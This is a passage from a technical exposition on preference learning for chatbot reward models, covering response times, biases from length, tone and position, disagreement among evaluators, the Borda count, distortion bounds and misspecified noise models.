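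When each pair has only one answer, dividing by time requires a reward model to predict the average time for each pair, and any error in that prediction carries over to the reward. If the predicted time is 10% too high, the estimated utility difference is 9% too low. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction based on the gap between actual and predicted times, multiplied by a rough first estimate of the utility difference. If that first estimate and the predicted time are both 10% too high, the corrected estimate is off by less than 1%. Their method outperformed training on choices alone in a test with pairs of images, but they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test didn't check whether people follow that model.

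There is less evidence from real people. Sun, Xu and Wei used data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. A model was given 16 of a new person's choices and predicted others. It was right 63.1% of the time from choices alone and 70.5% with response times. For people like those in its training data, the gain was smaller, from 67.5% to 71.0%. In simulations, adding response times reduced accuracy for people like those in the training data but greatly improved it for people unlike them.

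Response times may also help when anonymous evaluators disagree. Suppose nine out of ten evaluators think A is 0.5 units better, and the tenth thinks B is 6 units better. A wins 56% of the choices, although B is better by 0.15 units on average. The tenth evaluator's quick answers would reveal her stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighting answers suitably by speed recovers the average utility difference, even if each evaluator answers only once, as long as everyone has the same boundary. On real choices between earlier and later payments, estimates from choices alone stayed biased as the data grew, while estimates that also used response times did not.

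However, the weighting is sensitive to careless answers. With a boundary of 1/2, an answer given in a fifth of the average time for a tie counts about 26 times as much as one given in exactly that time, so someone who clicks without reading would appear to have a very strong preference.

### Ranking answers by speed

ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2025, avoids assuming any formula for response times. It sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as those by one annotator. Within each group, it assumes only that faster answers reflect larger utility differences. For a group of two, in which the reward model predicts a gap of x for the faster choice and y for the slower, the method maximizes

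e^x / (e^x + e^y + 1) × e^y / (e^y + 1)

With x = 2 and y = 0.5, this probability is 0.46, and with the gaps swapped it is 0.14. The Bradley-Terry probability of the two choices is 0.55 in both cases, because it does not depend on which answer came first. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can include comparisons without recorded times.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance using only 61% to 83% as much data. The real response times came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments on each pair. When grouped by annotator and text length, these times were not a useful sign of preference strength. One likely reason is that they included the time annotators spent rating the strength of each preference and explaining their choices.

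Other signals did better on the same data. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking by the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" ratings gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Bradley-Terry would use agreement if it had enough repeated judgments, so this result supports inferring preference strength from how often annotators choose each item. Measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair, which most datasets lack.

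Reading time is probably the largest obstacle to using response times for chatbot answers. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time needed to take in a question may be roughly constant for images but can depend on the text. At 250 words a minute, two answers of 500 words take four minutes to read. If deliberation then takes 20 seconds for a tie and 12 seconds at d = 3, a 5% difference in reading speed is enough to hide the effect. Grouping pairs by length removes some of this variation, but it doesn't help when an evaluator stops reading a bad answer halfway through or is interrupted. Echenique and colleagues argue for recording times because it takes almost no extra effort, and they say that standard preference datasets do not yet include them. A useful record would separate reading from deciding, for example by hiding the answer buttons until the evaluator has finished both texts.

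### Effort that depends on the stakes

Evaluators also choose how hard to think, which may be why higher pay slowed people down in Duffy and Smith's line experiment. If the boundary were fixed, higher pay would increase the drift and make people faster, so they may have raised the boundary because more was at stake. But a higher boundary should also have made them more accurate, and their accuracy did not detectably improve.

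Economists model such effort as *rational inattention*. A person can learn as much as she likes about her options, but attention has a price, c, for each unit of information. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, the log odds of her choice are

log(p / (1 − p)) = d/c + log(q / (1 − q))

where q is how often she picks A across all the situations she might face. If she has no reason to favor either option beforehand, q is 1/2 and the formula is Bradley-Terry with c as the temperature. Noise on close pairs is then a sensible economy, because closer attention would cost her more than it gained.

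This account assumes that the person gains more from choosing correctly when d is larger, but annotators usually gain nothing themselves from a better chatbot answer. If they earn the same bonus for every correct choice, the theory predicts the same error rate for lines that differ by a millimeter and lines that differ by a centimeter, because the entropy cost doesn't depend on how alike two items are. That is implausible, so a realistic theory has to make fine distinctions harder.

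The formula's second term matters most for close pairs. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the longer of two answers is better, and whichever answer is better is better by 0.1 units. At c = 1, reading is worthwhile only if her initial confidence is below σ(0.1), or 52.5%. Hers is higher, so she picks the longer answer every time without reading either. If the difference were 3 units, the limit would be 95.3%, and she would read. When two answers are close in utility, an evaluator may therefore consistently choose the one she already expected to be better.

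## Bias and disagreement on close pairs

We can add a bias to the Bradley-Terry formula as a *cue*, something that sways an evaluator apart from the items' utilities, such as length, position on the screen or a confident tone. If the cue is worth c units to A, and c is negative when it favors B, then

P(A over B) = σ(d + c)

Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 units, but B is longer, and the evaluator's preference for length adds 0.5 units to B. A then wins only σ(−0.3), or 43%, of comparisons. The majority of 100 answers favors B about 92% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 almost always does, so collecting more data makes the wrong ranking more likely. When A is better by 2 units, the same preference for length lowers A's share from 88% to 82%, so A still wins most comparisons. A cue such as length reverses the order only when it favors the worse item and its effect is larger than the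 utility difference.

### Length, tone and waiting time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chatbot ranking built from comparisons people made during their own conversations. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If we set ties aside and assume position made no difference, the longer response won about 77% of these choices, a lead of 1.2 units. Some of that lead may reflect real quality, since a longer response can contain more of what the user needed.

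Tone is similarly associated with winning. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, very enthusiastic responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

Length matters less in some datasets. In the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But the two responses in most pairs were about equally long, so these averages are weak evidence of how people react to a 2,000-token gap.

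Other evidence suggests that longer answers can win without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical questions were longer, and that answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

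Waiting time may also affect which response people prefer. Scale AI's users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena, suggests that the opposite may happen, with faster responses seeming more fluent or reliable. Scale AI's finding is a correlation, and slower chatbots may differ from faster ones in ways that its analysis left out.

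### Correcting for position

Language models used as judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested such judges in several languages and found that they favored the first response on every criterion. When judging overall quality, they chose whichever response came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found the opposite bias. Its AI annotators agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each judge and prompt.

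The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this if the first position adds a constant amount to a response's apparent utility. If that amount is 0.5 units, moving A from second place to first raises its choice probability by 24 percentage points at d = 0, but by only 5 at d = 3.

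Researchers can correct for position because they control it. In the example with d = 0.2, suppose the cue is position instead of length, the item on the favored side gains 0.5 units, and A appears on each side half the time. A then wins 54.7% of comparisons, compared with 55.0% without the cue. Finding the better item takes about 305 answers instead of 270, so random placement turns the bias into a little extra noise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends random placement as standard practice and notes that survey respondents show similar order effects. Researchers can also estimate the effect of position by adding a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry model, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

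### Style control in chatbot rankings

Swapping sides does nothing about length, because the longer response stays longer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) instead estimates the effect of style from the votes. LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, added style terms to the Bradley-Terry regression, including one based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths gives the same gap more weight between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The regression estimates each chatbot's utility together with the weight of each style term, and the ranking uses only the utilities.

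After LMSYS normalized the terms, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of the length term would thus raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. In Scale AI's later ranking, controls for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

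Both analyses are observational. If a chatbot writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, the length term may include some of the effect of the explanations. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomized trials. Researchers could, for example, pad an answer and see whether people prefer the padded version.

Another approach is to ask separate questions about accuracy, language and other qualities. *Style Over Substance* reports that this improved the judgments of language models, especially about facts, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. Reward-model data is even harder to clean up if small amounts of bias matter. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples making up less than 1% of the data gave a model a significant bias toward certain formats.

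### Two meanings of an even split

An even split doesn't always mean that a pair is close, as in the earlier example of evaluators who cared about either causes or numbers. If A wins half of its comparisons with B, the evaluators might all be indifferent, or half might prefer A by 3 units and the other half B by 3 units.

Asking each evaluator the same question twice distinguishes these cases. An indifferent evaluator has a 50% chance of giving the same answer both times. For one with a preference of 3 units, the chance is 0.953² + 0.047², or 91%. If 20 evaluators each answer twice, about 10 will repeat their choice in the first case and 18 in the second. This assumes the evaluators have forgotten their first answer and don't favor one side.

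Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to distinguish indifference from disagreement without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person to predict the joint probability of that person's two choices. The researcher then enters the same comparison as both members of the pair. In the example, the probability that a randomly drawn person picks A both times is 25% if everyone is indifferent and 45% if the population is divided. The method requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

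### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose 51% of people prefer A by 0.2 units, and 49% prefer B by 4 units. On average, B is better by 1.86 units. If nobody makes errors, A wins 51% of the votes. With Bradley-Terry noise, A's share is

0.51 × σ(0.2) + 0.49 × σ(−4) = 29%

The people who prefer A do so only slightly, so nearly half of their votes go to B by mistake. The people who prefer B do so strongly and rarely vote for A by mistake. Because of this noise, the vote totals reflect how strongly people prefer each item, and B gets more votes.

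A's share rises to 45% at a temperature of T = 0.1, and A wins a majority below about T = 0.05. More careful evaluators can therefore produce a collective choice with lower average utility.

Noise in evaluators' choices reveals the strength of their preferences only up to a point. A minority that already picks B almost every time can't add much to B's share by preferring it more strongly. This is why A won in the earlier example, where nine evaluators slightly preferred A and one strongly preferred B.

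### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns from such a population. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or instructions. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks items by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an item beats the others.

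We can see why from the conditions for the best fit. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted utilities û satisfy, for each item A,

Σ σ(û(A) − û(B)) = Σ P(A over B)

where both sums run over all the other items B. The model's predicted wins for A equal its actual wins. Items with higher fitted utilities have more predicted wins, so the items with more actual wins must be the ones with higher fitted utilities.

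Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information. If 80% of users choose answers without it and 20% choose answers with it, the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though including it has higher average utility. This assumes that users always choose the answer they prefer. If the majority's preference were worth 0.1 units of utility, the minority's were worth 4, and the choices had Bradley-Terry noise, answers with the information would win 58% of comparisons.

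The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds disturbances that are independent and have the same distribution for every item. But in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for error-free choices, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to noisy ones, including those that follow Bradley-Terry.

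The Borda count also depends on which items people compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses, whose average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the responses that evaluators see, training ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest, though nobody's preferences have changed. They also looked at 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using utilities estimated for groups with different political leanings. Choosing alternatives non-uniformly could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, or 20%.

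Another of their examples shows how a compromise can win. One third of people give a long summary a utility of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third swap the values of the long and short summaries. The rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Both pairs look close, although two thirds of the people strongly prefer one of the other summaries to the medium one.

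### Learning the spread as well as the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide range warns developers that people may disagree about a response, or may have judged it by different standards.

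They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method detected the mixture without information about which criterion each annotator had used.

They then scored responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for 13% when it scored each response near the bottom of that response's range, but for 32% when it used average scores, so the improvement depended on the cautious scoring. With cautious scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

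Noise within each evaluator can also produce a wide range, and this method counts that noise as hidden context too. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains several reward functions, so that the share of functions that prefer A matches the share of people who do. This represents a minority's view, but the choice shares alone still aren't enough to tell how much of the split is noise.

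Information about the evaluators makes it possible to recover average utilities exactly from the noise in their answers. Shirali and colleagues suppose that one person from each group judges every pair, and they train only on unanimous answers. If there are two equally large groups, and one prefers A by 0.2 while the other prefers B by 4, the odds of both people picking A rather than both picking B are e^0.2 × e^(−4) = e^(−3.8). Dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives −1.9, the average utility difference. In a test with three simulated groups, training this way raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the method discards every comparison on which the groups disagree, and they prove that with more than three groups, any direct method of this kind must do this.

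### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They define *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method chooses. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that her choices have Bradley-Terry noise, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

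Suppose one fifth of people give A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A 0 and every other response 0.1. At T = 0.2, A wins 50.1% of its comparisons, and comparisons between any two other responses split evenly. Every pair is close, but A's average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08. A method that can't identify A loses a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

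(1/(2T)) × (1 + e^(−1/T)) / (1 − e^(−1/T))

which is 1.08 at T = 1 and 5.0 at T = 0.1. For the Borda count, the distortion is at most the square of this, or 1.17 and 25. The bound is lower at higher temperatures because the logistic curve is then almost straight over the range of utilities, so vote shares nearly reflect average differences. With limited data, a higher temperature also has a cost, since each answer carries less information.

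These bounds apply when the language model can choose any response. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially in 1/T. For example, suppose most comparisons involve a response C that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model then ranks A and B mainly by how often each beats C, so a tiny minority who love B can put it ahead of A even though most people prefer A to B. The penalty also keeps the language model from choosing C.

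*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by dropping the reward model. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the best possible bound, even with the penalty. This guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary training may do as well or better on real preferences.

### Preferences that run in a circle

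Nash learning needs only the choice probability for each pair, so it can use a *general preference model*, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. The model doesn't need to give each response a utility, and it can represent cycles in preferences.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example in which one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry fits equal utilities and predicts 50% for every pair. Nash learning would give each response a third of the time. But a general preference model has more to learn, because it can't infer how A compares with C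 from how each compares with B.

Xiao and colleagues also ask why reward models work well in practice if they can rank a response below one that most people like less. They attribute this to datasets usually having one label per pair. Each label then gives one response 100% of the vote, and a model fitted to all the pairs ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, so a response that beats every rival comes first. This ranking follows majority preference only if the labels do, and when people split 51 to 49, a single label matches the majority only 51% of the time. For pairs with several labels, they propose training on the majority's choice alone. That makes the model follow majorities, but it discards information about preference strength, because a 51% majority and a 99% majority are treated the same.

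### Evaluators who differ in reliability

Evaluators may share the same utilities but differ in how well they judge them. A simple model gives each evaluator j her own temperature:

P(A over B) = σ(d/T_j)

Suppose an expert has a temperature of 0.5 and each novice has one of 2. At d = 1, the expert is right 88% of the time and a novice 62%. The log odds of a correct answer are d/T, so the expert's answer carries four times as much weight as a novice's. She therefore outweighs three novices who disagree with her, whereas a majority vote would side with them.

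One temperature per person may be too simple, because a doctor can judge medical answers reliably but be careless with poetry. *The Expertise Problem* lets reliability depend on both the person and the part of the task. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's answer is likely to match her own values, given what she knows. The resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

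*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what the evaluator believes the AI did. If she can't check a citation and assumes it is real, her choice reflects how much she likes an answer with a real citation. A developer who knew she believed this would not conclude that she values invented citations.

Without known correct answers, developers have to estimate reliability from agreement, so they can mistake dissent for carelessness. Suppose 90 evaluators prefer answers that give causes and 10 consistently prefer answers that give numbers. A model with one shared utility will give the 10 low reliability estimates and reduce their weight. Repeated comparisons can prevent this, just as they distinguish the two kinds of even split.

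### Whether choices can separate bias from values

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that bias is much harder to separate from values than noise is. In his example, a person values a keyboard at $25, with noise that has a standard deviation of $5. If someone first asks for the last two digits of his social security number, his valuation becomes three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of that number. Averaged over many numbers, it rises to about $31. Noise alone can't explain this, since the average of 100 valuations would then have a standard error of only $0.50. The keyboard may be worth $25 to him and the number may bias his answer, or he may be unbiased and really value the keyboard more when the number is high. Both explanations fit the data equally well and are about equally simple, so we can't choose between them by collecting more data or by preferring the simpler theory.

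If length adds 0.5 units to an answer's appeal, the choice probabilities are the same whether we call this a bias or part of the answer's utility. A chapter in Manning's edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends the second reading, arguing that style is a source of value and that people gain something from a chatbot they find more fun. *compar:IA* describes stylistic bias as difficult to separate from genuine preference. We can use style control to remove the effect of length from a ranking, but we have to decide on other grounds whether to remove it.

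The argument is weaker for position bias. If we assume that an answer has the same utility on the left as on the right, we can detect the bias by swapping the sides. The same method works for the keyboard example, because a researcher can assign the numbers at random and assume that they don't change the keyboard's value. Few people would dispute these assumptions, though Armstrong could correctly reply that they don't come from the choices.

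When a possible source of bias is part of the answer itself, such as its length, researchers need evidence about what people would choose after closer examination. They can have evaluators check the facts, point out what each answer leaves out, and then ask again, much as Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons of summaries. An evaluator who still prefers the longer answer probably values something in it, but if she changes her mind, that is a reason to count her first choice as an error.

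## What a wrong noise model does to the learned reward

A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions about how the data arose are false. Bradley-Terry is misspecified for the child with the bicycles and the pony, for evaluators who tend to choose the left-hand answer, and for groups whose members want different things. Training does not reveal the misspecification, because the loss still falls and the reward model still scores every response.

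### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose evaluators pick A over B with probability p, and a model predicts q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also serves as the penalty for leaving the reference model, measures the mismatch for this pair:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the true choice probabilities. If those probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the match is exact for every pair in the data. Otherwise, the nearest model depends on which pairs the developer collected.

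In this example, evaluators compare three essays, A, B and C. B and C are written in the same style, so evaluators easily see that B is better. A is slightly better than B, but its style is so different from C's that evaluators find A and C hard to compare. The table shows the true choice probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model for each of three ways of collecting data.

| Pair | True choice probability | All pairs equally often | A–B ten times as often | A–B never |
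|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% | 53% | 14% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% | 60% |

When all pairs appear equally often, each prediction is wrong by the same 12 percentage points. This error reverses the predicted preference only for the close pair, so the model ranks B above A, although most evaluators prefer A. The model ranks A first once comparisons between A and B make up more than three fifths of the data. Collecting more data in equal proportions would leave the errors and the ranking unchanged.

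Pukdee and colleagues also show that data can fit the formula perfectly for reasons unrelated to anyone's utility. Suppose a developer uses no evaluators, takes every "chosen" response from a good language model, and independently takes every "rejected" one from a bad model. The choice probabilities then follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good model is to write it than the bad model. A response that the good model writes 3% of the time and the bad model 1% of the time has a score of log 3, or 1.10. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure how much people value the responses.

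### Damage to the order and damage to the gaps

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be wrong about how much better one is than another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call a reward model *order consistent* if it ranks responses as their true utilities do. They argue that many purposes require only order consistency, not accurate choice probabilities. For example, if a reward model is used to pick the best of three chatbot responses, the same response has the highest score whether the scores are 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 10 and 11.

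The gaps between scores matter when training averages scores over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a chatbot can give a cautious answer worth 2 units, or guess and give an answer worth 3.5 units half the time and 0 the other half. Guessing is worth 1.75 on average, so caution is better. If a reward model scores the right guess at 5 and the other two answers correctly, it still ranks all three in the right order, but guessing now earns 2.5 on average, so training will favor guessing.

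The size of the reward gaps also matters when developers trade reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength β, so a developer can compensate by doubling β. But no single value of β can compensate when only the large gaps double.

If the shape of the curve is the only false assumption and all pairs appear equally often, the learned reward still ranks items in the correct order. Of any two items, the one with higher utility beats every third item more often, so it wins more comparisons in total, and Bradley-Terry training ranks items by their total wins. When some pairs appear more often than others, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if the noise is normal, items C, D, B and A can have utilities of 0, 1.6, 3.0 and 3.2, while evaluators compare only A with D, D with C, and B with C. The logistic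 curve turns each difference of 1.6 into 1.67, which puts A at 3.35, and turns the difference of 3.0 between B and C into 3.47. B then ranks above A because the logistic curve exaggerates one large difference more than two small ones.

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model which predicts evaluators' labels well will also tend to order utilities correctly. The proof assumes that the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. At the 73% agreement rate mentioned earlier, evaluators err on at least 16% of pairs, so no reward model can match more than about 84% of their labels. The guarantee is also uninformative for close pairs, because its lower bound on the chance of a correct order is roughly the square of the evaluators' accuracy, which is only 28% when they are right 52.5% of the time.

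### Twelve thousand runs

Their alternative to Bradley-Terry trains a classifier to predict, from a single response, whether that response won its comparison, and uses the log odds of winning as the score. This works with standard tools such as decision trees as well as neural networks. But a response's chance of winning depends on the responses it is compared with, so the score depends on how the developer chose the pairs.

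Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs across six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the "true" utilities, and simulated annotators preferred one response to another with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in true utility and β here measures the annotators' skill. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The researchers then had each trained reward model pick the best of 500 responses and measured the true utility of its picks.

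Bradley-Terry and the classifiers both did worse as noise increased, but the classifiers declined less. Bradley-Terry was better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model did worse in these comparisons even though the data were drawn from its own formula. A correct noise curve therefore does not guarantee the best reward model when data are limited and noisy. Picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment would not reveal distorted gaps between them.

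### Where small errors become large ones

A small error in a choice probability p causes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the estimated utility difference. Mistaking 50% for 51% shifts the estimate by 0.04 units, while mistaking 99% for 98% shifts it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude from a similar formula that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

Errors of this kind spread to pairs that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, describe data in which A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. Two reward models, trained with different random seeds, might learn 99.99% and 98.01% for A over C, each within about one point of the data. The first then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't match its formula),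 and the second predicts 50%. If A and B each beat C about half the time, an error of one point would move the prediction by only about one point. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth link function that rises from 0 to 1 is similarly sensitive to small errors when preferences are nearly certain, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one doesn't solve the problem.

To test whether language models have the same problem, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of the examples comparing them, the second beat the third in anywhere from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the model from almost never preferring one animal of the missing pair to almost always preferring it. Some of these swings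 occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

They see a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and keeping the other predictions stable. IPO sets a finite target for each label, which favors stability. They also recommend collecting rankings of three or more items, because the probability of a full ranking changes less when other probabilities shift. Some of that advantage may be superficial, since any one ranking of many items already has a small probability.

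Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study more generally how accurate a model of people must be for the rewards inferred from it to be reliable. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they prove that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behavior. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. The result is encouraging because it means that gradual improvements in the model reduce the worst possible error in the reward. Bradley-Terry needs some restriction for such a bound to hold, since the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

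Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate seek to describe exactly which false assumptions each standard model of behavior can tolerate. A simple example is a wrong temperature, which multiplies every utility by the same number and so leaves the best response unchanged.

### What simulated evaluators can test

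*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests how strongly noise affects the value of additional data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled 300,000 pairs of responses, either without error or with Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. Without noise, the highest true reward they achieved grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

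The same pattern held with a third of the labels changed. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 95% of the variation in the achieved reward, compared with 99% without noise. These percentages describe how well the formula fits the shape of the growth, so the noise could still have done harm. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed for the pattern to appear clearly when labels are noisy.

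The 33.6% figure is also weak evidence about other kinds of error. Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses pairs with close utilities, where a mistake loses little utility. Inattentive evaluators, or evaluators who all prefer longer answers, could produce the same number of wrong labels on very different pairs.

Aouad and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues all drew their noisy labels from the logistic curve, so none of their experiments can test that curve. A better simulation would draw labels from another model, fit Bradley-Terry to them, and check which pairs the fitted model puts in the wrong order. For example, the noise could grow with the distance between two responses, as it seems to for rectangles. Only repeated judgments by people can establish whether real noise behaves that way.

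### Correcting for flipped labels

Suppose something reverses each label with the same known probability ε, whatever the pair. This shrinks every majority but leaves the order intact, so a correction matters mainly for the gaps. Write ℓ(Δr) for the usual loss, −log σ(Δr). The corrected loss

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δr) − εℓ(−Δr)) / (1 − 2ε)

has the same average over flipped labels as the usual loss has over clean ones. Since ℓ(−Δr) = ℓ(Δr) + Δr, it simplifies to

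ℓ(Δr) − εΔr / (1 − 2ε)

The correction thus lowers the loss for larger gaps. With ε = 0.1, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons gets a gap of 0.51 instead of 0.41. But on a pair with only one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap grows, which worsens the problem of infinite gaps. Developers can instead include the flip rate in the predicted probability, as in the lapse formula. One contradictory label then adds at most −log ε to the loss, or 2.3 when ε = 0.1.

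Both versions fail if the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose a developer sees that 33.6% of labels are wrong and corrects for flips at that rate, but the errors came from Bradley-Terry noise, which the usual loss already accounts for. The correction turns a true difference of 0.1 into 0.31 and makes every difference above 0.68 infinite.

### Learning the curve from the data

DPO assumes that the link function is the logistic curve. The method in Kallus's *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the link function from the labels instead. For each candidate language model, it computes the reward gap the model implies for every pair, then finds the curve that best predicts the labels from those gaps. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. The method then selects the candidate whose best curve makes the labels most probable.

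Suppose, for one candidate, evaluators chose the favored response in 55% of pairs with small gaps, 52% with medium gaps and 70% with large gaps. If the three groups are equally large, the best-fitting curve that never falls assigns 53.5% to the first two groups and 70% to the last. The curve doesn't have to pass through 50% at a gap of zero, so it could also account for a constant bias toward the response on the left, if the data include the display order.

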